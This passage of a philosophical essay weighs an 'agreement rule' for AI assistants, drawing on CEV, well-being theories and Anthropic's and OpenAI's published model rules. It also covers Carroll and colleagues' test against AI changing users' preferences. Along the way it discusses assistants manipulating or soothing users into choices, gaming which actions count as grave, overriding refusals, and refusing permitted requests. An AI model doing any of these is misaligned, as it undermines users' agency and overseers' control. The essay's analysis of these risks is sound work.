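A user may still object when the assistant declines to order her a burger. A defender of the rule can answer that it limits only the assistant's conduct, so she is free to phone the restaurant herself. This answer gets weaker as people delegate more to assistants. If the assistant controls her payments and the restaurant only takes orders from software, its refusal all but prevents her from buying the burger.

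The legitimacy argument also supports the veto from Alice's present preferences more strongly than the veto from her idealized ones. It gives a strong reason not to act on Alice when she refuses, much as Berlin and Kant argued, and a good reason not to exploit consent that rests on a mistake. But suppose Alice has read the results, understands them and asks for the burger anyway. Her permission is then about as valid as permission can be, and it is hard to see why a predicted version of herself should have to confirm it. An assistant that still declines must be relying on the argument from error or on some view about what is good for her.

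### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge is the nearest thing in the AI literature to a veto held by present people. The judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person chosen by the programmers, might preview the future under CEV and would then return only one bit of information, approving or vetoing it.

The judge gets a single bit, which is enough to veto the future but not to edit it. A judge who could send back detailed instructions would be ruling the world, and even a one-bit veto worries Yudkowsky. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to build such an AI, and advises them to surround their judge with safeguards so that they don't discover that everyone ends up an atheist and feel tempted to meddle.

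Adding a Last Judge resembles the agreement rule, because a future then needs both the support of humanity's idealized wishes and the consent of somebody alive now. However, the judge decides for the whole species, so almost nobody's present wishes are consulted. The judge also rules only once, on an entire future, instead of on each action as under the agreement rule. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge would be necessary.

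He leaves it open because of a general safety rule, which is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". He wouldn't start the AI irrevocably until it had proved significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He thinks a mature theory would tell them whether this verification needs a judge. On this view, the present veto protects against error, and people could drop it once the AI made fewer errors than they did. Someone who accepts the legitimacy argument would want to keep the veto even then, because an AI can predict Alice perfectly without having asked her.

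The judge's job would be very hard. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gives every infant whatever that infant's extrapolated wishes favour. Infants may have no wish to become ordinary adults, so the AI might turn them into strange "super-infants" instead. The judge would see weeping parents, read wise-sounding justifications from moral philosophy, and have to decide whether this was a reason to shut the AI down.

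### Theories of well-being with two conditions

Even if both arguments so far are right, the agreement rule blocks some actions that would have done good. This loss could be much smaller if, as some philosophers think, a person benefits from something only when it meets two conditions. An action that meets only one of them may do the person no good.

These views start from the idea that a person's good can't be wholly alien to them. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton's remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good might fail to engage him in any way. Railton adds that it must engage him "at least if he were rational or aware". This condition rules out things that wouldn't engage even an idealized Alice, but the actual Alice's indifference or dislike doesn't rule anything out. Similarly, the clear fluids can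 be good for Lonnie even if he loathes them.

Connie Rosati's two-tier internalism, which Hawkins describes in order to criticize, gives the actual person a larger role. On this view, a choice is good for Alice only if it meets two conditions. First, under ideally authoritative conditions, meaning conditions so favourable that her judgments about her own good would be correct, she would want her actual self to make the choice, imagining that she was about to take that self's place. Second, under ordinary conditions, when she is awake, sober, and free of delusions, depression and violent emotion, she would care about what her ideal self would want for her.

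This two-tier condition is close to the agreement rule, but present Alice has to care about her ideal self's advice in general and needn't want the particular thing advised. Suppose she refuses to see the dietitian but cares what a wiser Alice would recommend, and a wiser Alice would recommend going. Both tiers are then met, but the agreement rule still forbids the AI from booking the appointment.

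Rosati needs a description of ideal conditions that reliably reveal a person's good and that everyone regards as authoritative. Hawkins doubts that any description could meet both requirements, because people disagree about which conditions deserve authority. One example is Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud may care a great deal about what she would want under the conditions she trusts, but those may be nothing like the conditions under which she would recognize what is good for her.

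Hawkins requires a good to connect with a person's psychology only when it arrives. If Alice is aware of something, it can be intrinsically good for her at that time only if she responds to it positively or values it in some continuing way. She need not have wanted it beforehand. Miserable Martha is an artist whose bouts of depression improve her work. A medicine would end them and make her less creative, but it would also give her healthy relationships and other rewarding pursuits. Hawkins supposes that this would be the best life open to her and thinks Martha might not be attracted to it at all, even on a good day and fully informed. On this view, taking the medicine can be the best choice for Martha now, although the agreement rule would forbid an AI to arrange it against her wishes.

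The political philosophers Will Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin accept an endorsement constraint, which *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) explains as the view that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses it. On what Dworkin calls the additive view, love and achievement have value on their own, and endorsing them adds more. He prefers the constitutive view, on which nothing in a life contributes value in its own right without endorsement. On this view, a misanthrope who thinks other people's love is worthless gains nothing from having it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes a strong version of the constraint, on which endorsement is necessary for an activity to have any value, from a weak one, on which an unendorsed activity has less value than it could have.

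The theory most like the agreement rule is James Griffin's, which began with informed desires and then added the requirement that the person actually have them. Suppose a fully informed version of someone would want to study quantum physics, but the actual person has no interest in it. According to Griffin, studying it would benefit this person only if they want to by the time they do it. The agreement rule has nearly the same two conditions but differs in timing. An AI could meet Griffin's condition by enrolling a reluctant student and waiting for the interest to develop, whereas the agreement rule requires the student to want the course before the AI acts.

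Other hybrid theories combine a present attitude with objective value. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi, 2025) describes a version in which a swim in the lake adds to someone's well-being only if swimming is objectively good for them and they endorse it. Requiring endorsement avoids the conclusion that an artist benefits from creating a masterpiece she disowns, while requiring objective value avoids the conclusion that someone benefits from staring at the ceiling all day just because they want to.

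Intropi also discusses an argument by Serena Olsaretti that gives an AI a practical reason to get agreement first. Olsaretti thinks people are less likely to endorse a good thing when someone forces it on them, so force can destroy part of the intended benefit. In Intropi's illustration, a flight attendant exercises every week because her airline would take her off flights if she gained weight. Without that threat, she would exercise a little less often but wholeheartedly, for her own sake. Olsaretti recognizes that her claim is empirical and has exceptions. For example, people who are made to eat properly may be glad to be well nourished.

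*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* shows why a defender of the agreement rule can't simply borrow the hybrid theorists' conclusions. Because of values he learned as a child, a racist may want other people to suffer, and he might keep those values no matter how many facts he learned. His present and idealized wishes would then agree on something that a hybrid theory counts as worthless. The paper also gives a reason to consult the actual person as well as the idealized one. If a trusting man's fully informed self learned that his wife and lifelong best friend had been having an affair for years, that self might become guarded and suspicious, and want things that don't suit the trusting man at all.

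### When only one condition holds

If these theories were right and closely matched the agreement rule, most of the seemingly good actions the rule blocks would not be good. Critics reply that many things benefit people while meeting only one of the two conditions.

Richard Arneson, who once held that welfare was preference satisfaction, imagines a woman named Samantha who has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has unthinkingly accepted a shallow and silly aesthetic theory. Arneson finds it absurd that her bad theory could cancel the value of the achievement for her, though he agrees that she would be even better off if she appreciated the poem. In a second version, Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but a Stoic philosophy has convinced her that attachments make a life worse. The endorsement constraint implies that the relationship does not make her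 life better.

*The Missing Desires Objection* replies that such people are much rarer than philosophers suppose. Nearly everyone has stable desires for health, friendship, accomplishment and the other basic goods, even if they seldom notice these desires. A recluse may want friends but fear being hurt. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but believe that any effort would fail. In the very few cases where someone has no desire for one of these goods, the paper argues, we lack good grounds for insisting that they would benefit from it.

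This is a reasonable defence of the hybrid theory, but it makes the theory less useful as support for the agreement rule. The person must want a general good, such as health, but needn't want the particular thing that provides it. Someone who dislikes taking medicine still benefits from the healing, because she wants to be well. Alice also wants to be well. If seeing the dietitian would improve her health, the hybrid theory counts that improvement as a benefit to her, even though she refuses the appointment. The agreement rule still blocks the booking, so it deprives her of something that counts as a benefit even under a theory with two necessary conditions.

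Hawkins's discussion of severe depression supports a similar conclusion. In Hawkins's view, someone who can't respond positively to her family's love gets no intrinsic benefit from it at the time, but the family should still try to get her into treatment because she can't appreciate her own situation. So a philosopher can hold that benefit requires certain present attitudes and still deny that a present refusal settles what others ought to do.

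Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that something is good for a person if they care about it sufficiently and in the right way, if it has the right kind of value independently of their attitudes, or both. He objects to the usual hybrid theories, which require both, because meeting either condition often seems to be enough. On his theory, Samantha's poem would count as good for her, and so would an odd hobby that a person loves but that has little objective worth.

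Even if Van Weelden is right about value, an AI should not necessarily act whenever an action fits either the person's present or idealized preferences. In the invented example, that policy would allow 69.3 good actions but also 10.8 bad ones. In a theory of well-being, we can assume that Samantha's poem is excellent, but an assistant has to judge whether something is excellent and may be wrong. It can therefore have good reason to use a stricter test for acting than the one that determines whether an action is actually good.

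*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a compromise in which something on the list of objective goods benefits a person unless they would rationally reject it. It still benefits them if they want it, recognize its value without much wanting it, or are indifferent to it. Samantha's poem benefits her too, because her contempt for it wouldn't survive careful thought. A rejection counts only if it persists after sincere reflection, without false information, cognitive distortion or psychological damage. The paper gives the example of a state that promotes the nuclear family because intimate relationships are good for people. If someone has thought hard about the alternatives and still finds that kind of family meaningless for her life, her rejection counts.

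The agreement rule partly overlaps with conditional objectivism, because it allows an action when one set of preferences favours it and the other is neutral. The two views differ over unreasoned refusals. Under conditional objectivism, Alice's refusal of the dietitian counts only if she would still refuse after reflection, so someone has to judge whether she would. If the assistant makes that judgment, it can set aside any refusal it finds irrational, and Alice has no veto. The agreement rule accepts even silly refusals to avoid giving the assistant this power.

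Taken together, the theories of well-being show that what people actually care about is part of what makes things good for them. But they leave open the possibility that something a person refuses would still benefit them. The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on arguments about error and legitimacy.

### Vetoes or a weighted total

The calculation at the start leaves a problem for the agreement rule. In the independent case, the two checks disagree about 22.2 of the 100 actions, and 12.6 of these are good. The rule blocks all of them, although more than half would have turned out well. It might seem better to give each wish a weight and let strong feelings on one side outweigh weak ones on the other. If P and I now measure how strong the wishes are, the AI would act when

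**w × [P(a) − P(d)] + (1 − w) × [I(a) − I(d)] > 0,**

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the present wish. This rule can tell a mild objection from a fierce one. If Alice finds medication reminders slightly annoying and would be enormously grateful for them on reflection, the weighted total favours the reminders and the agreement rule forbids them.

When pieces of evidence are independent and their strength can be measured reliably, adding them up produces fewer errors than requiring each to pass a separate threshold, because a threshold ignores how far the evidence falls above or below it. So if an AI can measure both present and idealized preferences well, letting either one veto an action is not the best design on grounds of accuracy alone.

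The AI has to estimate the strength of the idealized preference, and an error in that estimate can change the decision. Suppose Alice refuses to see the dietitian with a strength of 5, idealized Alice would favour the visit with a strength of 3, and the two are weighted equally. The total is negative, so the assistant leaves her alone. If it overestimates the 3 as 30, it books the appointment. Under a veto, her refusal holds however large the error. The errors also won't be random, because an assistant that searches thousands of possible actions for the highest total will tend to find the ones whose benefits it has exaggerated most.

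Someone also has to choose w and put Alice's irritation and her hypothetical gratitude on the same scale, whereas the agreement rule needs only how each version of her ranks the options. For anyone persuaded by the legitimacy argument, Alice's refusal is a decision about what others may do to her, and a large enough benefit doesn't automatically override it.

A compromise is to add up the wishes but count objections more heavily. Yudkowsky describes something like this for CEV, which he says should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listen carefully for "no". If our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. While writing the same essay, he began to worry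 that rules requiring so much agreement for change might leave people unable to replace those rules with better ones, so he no longer wanted to build them in from the start unless they avoided this problem.

Arneson gives an example that clearly shows the drawback of a strict veto. Tom, a young adult, is so upset by a trivial disappointment, such as losing out on a job, that he wants to end his life to express his displeasure. He isn't mentally ill or misinformed, and he knows that he would soon forget the disappointment and live normally. Suppose that on reflection he would want to live. Under the agreement rule, an AI may not help him die, because on reflection he would reject that help, and it may not stop him or call anyone who could, because he now rejects any interference. A weighted total would let the rest of his life count for more than his brief displeasure. A defender of the agreement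 rule can make an exception for cases like Tom's, but the AI would then need a way to decide which cases are grave enough, and it would no longer require agreement for everything it does.

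## Requiring agreement only for some actions

An exception to the agreement rule could let an AI act on a person's idealized wish alone, as it would have to do to help Tom, or on their present wish alone, as it would have to do to get Alice a burger she would regret. The simplest intermediate rule makes only the exception for Alice. The AI needs the support of both wishes when a mistake would be grave or hard to undo, and otherwise it follows the present wish. Alice's assistant may then order the burger, but it may sell her house only if she wants the sale now and would still want it on reflection. The rule doesn't help Tom, because he refuses all interference and the AI still may not act against a present refusal.

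### Where a second check is worth having

In the earlier invented example, 70 of every 100 actions are good, and each wish independently favours 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are minor and 10 are grave. Each good action counts as 1, each bad minor action as −1, and each bad grave action as −20. The rules then compare as follows.

| When the AI needs both wishes | Net benefit, minor actions | Net benefit, grave actions | Total |
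|---|---|---|---|
| Never (present wish alone) | 51.3 | −5.7 | 45.6 |
| Always | 50.0 | 3.3 | 53.2 |
| For grave actions only | 51.3 | 3.3 | 54.6 |

The mixed rule does best, but only slightly better than requiring agreement for everything. Its advantage grows when most minor actions are good, which is probably true of the everyday tasks people give assistants. If 95% of the minor actions were good, the advantage would rise from about 1.4 to about 7, because the second check would then mostly block good actions.

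### Spread, muddle and distance

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes a more graded version of this idea. Yudkowsky varies how much agreement the AI needs according to what it would do and how well it can work out what people would want. He uses three measures of how well it can work this out, but calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. An AI might be confident that you will want a banana tomorrow, confident that you won't, or able to give only a 30% chance. The uncertainty may come from real randomness, a fact the AI doesn't know, or a calculation too long to carry out. Imagining a better version of someone can reduce or increase spread. A person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if someone hasn't decided what kind of person to be, that uncertainty makes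 many of their other decisions harder to predict.

Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's preferences. For example, you might not want a banana if you got it, but complain if you didn't. Better prediction wouldn't help the AI, because even if it foresaw both reactions perfectly, it couldn't satisfy you.

Distance ranges from wishes that a person would accept at once to wishes they would find incomprehensible. It also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero", so distance relates the idealized wish to the present one.

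Present and idealized preferences can agree on some questions within a topic and may differ on others. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different AIs, which today's Fred might not recognize as his own work. But today's Fred clearly wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

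### Why "don't do that" carries further than "do this"

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. He says coherence should be easier to counter than to create. How much coherence the AI needs depends on how it would change the future. It needs a lot to steer humanity into one narrow set of futures, but much less to keep humanity out of one. A warning against a narrow set of futures may also come from far more distant future selves.

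One reason for the difference is that wrongly steering people into a future usually does more harm than wrongly ruling one out. If the AI wrongly rules out one of 1,000 possible futures, people still have 999, but they lose that many if it wrongly steers them into one. The ruled-out future might have been the best, but one nearly as good would usually remain.

Spread, muddle and distance therefore weaken a recommendation ("do this") much faster than a warning ("don't do that"). Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Let u combine the three measures, and suppose that a recommendation keeps a fraction e^(−u) of its force while a warning keeps e^(−0.2u). At u = 3, the recommendation has about 5% of its force left and the warning about 55%. Our distant selves can still warn us, "Wait! Stop! You're going to predictably regret that!", when they have almost no power to make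 us do something we can't understand.

Under Yudkowsky's scheme, how much support a wish needs depends on how much of the future it closes off, however it is worded. "Don't let Alice eat anything except steamed vegetables" is worded as a prohibition, but it leaves her very few choices for dinner, so it would need nearly as much support as an instruction to feed her vegetables.

CEV is similar to the agreement rule in one respect. A recommendation has force only if it stays fairly close to what people already want, whereas a warning can count even when present people disagree with it. But a "no" in the agreement rule restrains only the AI, while in CEV it can also restrain people, as when the AI stops them from destroying cheesecakes that their distant future selves would treasure. Present wishes also have no veto of their own in CEV. They have influence mainly because a recommendation carries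 less weight the further it is from them.

When the extrapolation is too uncertain, Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait or stop rather than act on its best guess. If the course of humanity depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle for a young AI to handle a problem, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or go through a controlled shutdown. Stopping gives the programmers a chance to repair the AI. If it guessed instead, it would look from outside much like an AI that knew, and the programmers might not find out until they were living with the result.

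### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rules about coherence and influence. Two days after writing them, he realized that he had confused two purposes: describing a nice place to live, where the AI sets a few understandable background rules and leaves people to run their own lives, and designing the starting procedure that finds out what people want. He decided that the rules belonged to the first.

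He worried that inertia could leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The problem is worst when the requirement for agreement also applies to changing the requirement itself, because people who want to abolish compromise would have to compromise on how to abolish it. He would like to live in a world that required compromise for writing ordinary rules, but not for writing the rules for making rules.

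He seems to have kept the rule about stopping. Further on, he still expects the attempt to fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly" if the AI finds that it can't predict human moral judgments.

The retraction matters most for a system that governs everyone and that nobody can leave. Alice can change her assistant's settings or buy another assistant, so a strict rule about selling her house doesn't trap her in its designers' mistakes. It would begin to trap her if changing the settings also required the assistant to predict that her idealized self would approve.

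### A tolerance in place of a veto

A strict veto blocks actions that would cause only a moment's regret as well as those that would cause lasting horror. Kanwal and Tran instead limit how much conflict and regret an AI may cause. In their model, the AI looks for the course of events with the highest estimated well-being for the person among those that stay within several limits.

The first limit concerns inner coherence, meaning how well a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values support one another. A course of events τ passes if

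**J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,**

where the sum runs over every time t from 0 to T. Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, sₜ for the situation and what the person believes about it, and D_coh for how much the layers of preference disagree. The factor γ, which is at most 1, lets later conflict count for less, and ε_coh is the most total conflict the designers will tolerate.

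If each layer gives a ranking, one way to measure disagreement is to count the pairs that two layers put in opposite orders. Alice's craving might rank burger above pasta above salad, and her resolution might reverse that order, so they disagree about all three pairs. Suppose this conflict scores 0.6 on each of four Fridays. The total is 2.4 with γ = 1, which exceeds a tolerance of 2, but only 1.125 with γ = 0.5, which is within the tolerance.

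The second limit is the reflective-endorsement test, which caps how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at time T:

**J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.**

D_refl is high if the person can then see a readily available change that would have made things better by their own standards. Suppose Alice's dissatisfaction would be 6 out of 10 if her assistant had ordered every burger she asked for, 4 if it had refused them all, and 2 if it had reminded her of her resolution and then done as she asked. A tolerance of 3 allows only the reminders. A tolerance of 5 also allows the refusals, and the assistant chooses between the two by their estimated effect on her well-being.

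If ε_refl is zero, Alice must end up with no dissatisfaction, so none of these plans passes. Any regret rules out a course of action, much as it would under a veto, but the AI has no default to fall back on. Staying silent also fails if Alice would later wish the assistant had spoken up. With ε_coh at zero, every course fails if her craving and her resolution were already in conflict when the assistant arrived. The limits must also mean "at most" rather than "less than". Dissatisfaction can't fall below zero, so requiring it to be less than zero would exclude even a perfect outcome.

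Kanwal and Tran prefer limits of this kind partly because they expect Carroll and colleagues' unanimous test to recommend inaction too often. Their version is less strict, but it also relies on the judgment of the person Alice actually becomes by time T, who may be neither well informed nor calm. The result can depend on whether T is Saturday morning or her next blood test. Present Alice also has no veto. Her cravings count as one layer of her preferences, so an appointment she is refusing could still pass if she would be glad of it by time T.

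This still permits the assistant that soothes Alice's worries until she is content to eat badly, since she ends up with no complaints. Kanwal and Tran add further limits to rule it out. One caps how far her preferences with the assistant may differ from those she would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, both in total and at any one time. Another rules out an assistant that is expected to increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences. An assistant that persuaded her not to worry about a real danger would probably violate both.

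They don't specify how large any tolerance should be. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool with slight, temporary effects on people could do without most of them. This varies the requirements from system to system, whereas the simple intermediate rule varies them among the actions of one system.

### What developers' written rules require

AI companies that publish rules for their models haven't adopted either version. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and apparently still current, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. If the user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code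 works, Claude might consider whether to address the user's stress as well.

The constitution gives what a person would want on reflection a definite role in one area, reliance on the AI. Claude should accept only forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy to rely on Claude to write it, unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. This is the closest the constitution comes to the agreement rule, since the user must both want the help now and approve, on reflection, of depending on it. Even here, Claude needn't refuse in doubtful cases. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

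Askell and colleagues reserve strict rules for a few situations, such as when errors would be severe enough to make predictability critical, or when case-by-case judgment shouldn't be trusted. They otherwise prefer judgment, and they deny that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. They also include a small version of Yudkowsky's asymmetry in how Claude should treat text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the business running the product. Claude should be wary of such text if it would unlock behaviour that is normally off, but can comply with instructions to be more cautious, such as not to swear.

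OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the revised document's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

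Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the conflict between present and idealized wishes. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

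Berlin would have approved of that last requirement. Under it, a model that predicts the user will regret a choice has a reason to check with them but no authority to overrule them. Mowshowitz describes the approach as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. If Alice has read her test results and still wants the burger, a model following this passage would order it, whereas one following the agreement rule would refuse.

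Both companies have therefore written balancing rules, and neither generally requires a model to check that an action agrees with a person's predicted idealized preferences before taking it. Anthropic tests for reflective endorsement only in cases of reliance, and OpenAI instructs its models to prompt reflection when that seems useful. It is also hard to tell how either company's rules would work in a close case. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of OpenAI's new examples, so the examples teach little about cases where those considerations conflict.

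### Asking, explaining, waiting and taking things back

When Alice's wishes seem to differ, her assistant can ask what she meant or tell her what she may have overlooked, instead of simply acting or refusing. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI tells its models to check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection, ask for clarification and offer safer alternatives. These steps often remove the conflict, and they are a small burden when the decision is large but a greater one when it is small. If an assistant asks someone 50 questions a day, they will probably stop reading them, including important ones such as the one about the house.

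Waiting works well when a passing mood causes the conflict. If the assistant keeps the angry email as a draft until morning, Alice can decide again when she is calm, and nobody has to predict what she would say when calm. But a delay can also amount to a refusal. If a job offer expires at midnight, an acceptance sent the next morning is useless. And if Alice has said "send it now", holding the email overrides her while the delay lasts.

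A reversible step lets her find out what she thinks by trying it. Safahi (2026) points out in *Build the Undo First* that reversibility is a matter of degree. Renaming a file is easy to undo, while a message to everyone you know is permanent. Purchases with a return window, bookings with a cancellation fee, and deleted records that survive in a backup fall in between. Safahi complains that people who build AI agents concentrate on what the agents can do, so a system often contains no record of which actions it can undo.

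The chance that somebody will notice a mistake matters as much as the chance to undo it. Let p be the probability that an action is a mistake, r the probability that the person notices in time, c the cost of reversing it and L the loss if it stands. The expected cost is

**p × [r × c + (1 − r) × L].**

With p = 0.1, c = $20 and L = $500, an action that nobody can reverse costs $50 on average. That falls to $6.80 if people catch 90% of the mistakes, but only to $45.20 if they catch 10%. A free trial that turns into a yearly subscription, for example, is easy to cancel, but people often forget to.

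Mistakes do less harm when an action can be reversed, but that doesn't make the action permissible. If Alice has refused to see the dietitian, her assistant may not book a visit merely because she could cancel it. She would then have to cancel a visit she had already refused. Reversible actions are much better suited to cases where she wants something now but might regret it later.

### Deciding which actions are grave

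If agreement is required only for grave actions, someone has to decide which actions are grave, and that person or system controls how much protection the rule gives. An assistant that makes this decision can avoid the requirement by classifying the sale of a house as routine, or block an action it dislikes by classifying it as grave. How grave an action is can also depend on the person it affects. Serving a peanut sauce is a minor matter for most people, but it can kill someone with a severe allergy.

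With the invented figures, treating a grave action as minor loses about 0.9 of a unit on average, while treating a minor one as grave loses 0.015. If the assistant misclassified two of the ten grave actions, the mixed rule would do worse than requiring agreement for everything. If 95% of the minor actions were good, it would take eight such mistakes to make the mixed rule worse.

A defender can reply that the assistant should apply the strict rule whenever it is seriously unsure because, with the original figures, treating one grave action as minor does as much damage as treating about 60 minor ones as grave. Designers can also rely on features that other people can check, such as the sum of money, the cancellation terms and whether anyone else is affected. Relying on these features will misclassify some actions, but an assistant can't easily argue its way around them.

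Small actions that add up are harder to deal with. Five hundred Friday burgers might be grave even though no single one is. An assistant that classifies each order separately will never apply the strict rule, even if Alice would reject the whole series on reflection. Kanwal and Tran's approach is better here because they judge a whole course of events. A designer could borrow the idea by keeping a running total and requiring agreement once it passes some limit.

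Someone still has to choose the limits, and at present that is largely the developer. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets boundaries within which other companies direct their applications and users direct the model's work. Within those boundaries, Alice could set her own limit, such as requiring agreement for any payment over $1,000. The limit would then reflect her judgment about her own life, and she could set it when nothing is tempting her.

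But she may want to change the limit just when it gets in her way. If she can raise it to $50,000 just by asking, the strict rule gives her very little protection. If raising it requires her idealized approval, a mistaken prediction could hold her to the old limit indefinitely, a small-scale case of Yudkowsky's inertia. It would be better to let her lower the limit immediately but raise it only after a wait of, say, a week, if she still wants to. The assistant could then rely on her own answer a week later instead of guessing what she would say on reflection.

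## How much action passes the test

Suppose Alice's assistant has a long list of things it could do for her. She prefers 80% of them to doing nothing, and her idealized self would prefer 70%. The agreement rule allows only the actions that both prefer, which could be anywhere from 50% to 70% of the list. The share is 70% if Alice already wants everything she would want on reflection. It can't fall below 50%, because she rejects 20% of the list and her idealized self would reject 30%, so together they rule out at most half. If the two sets of preferences are independent, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the actions pass.

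More generally, if present wishes favour a share p of the actions and idealized wishes favour a share i, the share that passes lies between

**max(0, p + i − 1) and min(p, i).**

The lower limit is zero whenever p and i add up to 1 or less. With p = 0.5 and i = 0.4, anywhere from 0% to 40% of the list might pass.

These shares are a poor measure of how often the rule leaves the assistant unable to act, because Alice needs only one acceptable way to get dinner. If the assistant thinks of five, and each has an independent 56% chance of passing, at least one passes about 98% of the time. But options for the same task are rarely independent. If Alice refuses to see any dietitian, all five ways of booking one fail. So the rule may let the assistant help with most of Alice's life but not where she disagrees with her better-informed self, which may be where she most needs help.

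### When more judges have to agree

A designer may not know which idealization to trust. She could imagine Alice calm, Alice with a medical degree and Alice after ten years of reflection, and require all of them to agree. Suppose there are ten such judges, and each favours 90% of the actions, independently of the others and of Alice's present wishes. The share that passes is then

**0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.**

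Each judge approves more actions than Alice does, but requiring all of them to agree as well cuts the permitted actions from 80% of the list to about 28%. With twenty judges, less than 10% would remain.

The result depends heavily on how much the judges' objections overlap. If all ten judges object to the same actions, 72% of the list passes, as it would with one judge. If each objects to a different tenth of the list, nothing passes. Versions of one person presumably share most of their views, which suggests a figure well above zero. But a cautious designer has reason to add a judge only if that judge might notice something the others miss, and the objections of such judges overlap least.

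She could require only eight of the ten judges to approve. In the independent case, about 74% of the list would then pass. But the assistant could act over the objections of two judges, even if only those two knew about Alice's allergy.

### A test for preferences that an AI can change

Carroll and colleagues also require unanimity, but among the selves a person could actually become. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the AI takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step. A policy, written π, specifies which action the AI takes in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

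The extended model replaces the fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as the world, so the AI can influence the standard by which the person will later judge it.

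Every θ scores every step, including steps that happen while the person is in some other state. This matters because people have views about what should happen to them when they are no longer themselves. A sober man can object to what a friend might let him do when drunk. For a policy π that runs for H steps, the score from the standpoint of θ is

**EU_θ(π) = the expected value of R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H).**

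The model also includes an inaction policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person may still change under this policy, as people do without any AI. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

**EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,**

where a state is reachable if at least one policy the AI could follow has some chance of producing it.

Inaction always meets this condition, since it does exactly as well as itself. To keep the AI from settling for inaction when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues add a second condition and call the combination ParetoUD. The AI must pick an unambiguously desirable policy, and no other such policy may be at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

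The idea of unambiguous desirability comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody in it would do better by walking away. It is also related to a debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can produce that judgment, and asked that people approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to selves who appear neither at the start nor at the end.

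The test counts only reachable selves, meaning those the AI could bring about. If a drunk or deceived Alice is reachable, she has the same veto as a calm and well-informed one. Also requiring approval from an unreachable, idealized Alice would mean that fewer policies could pass.

The test's strictness protects people from being changed just because their changed selves would give higher scores. Many systems aim to satisfy people moment by moment, scoring each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this leads a system to influence a person even though both the original and the influenced self prefer inaction. The original self scores each step of inaction 5 and each step of influence 0, while the influenced self scores them 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction totals 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping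 totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a system that maximizes the total would influence the person. Unambiguous desirability rules this out because it only compares scores from the same self.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

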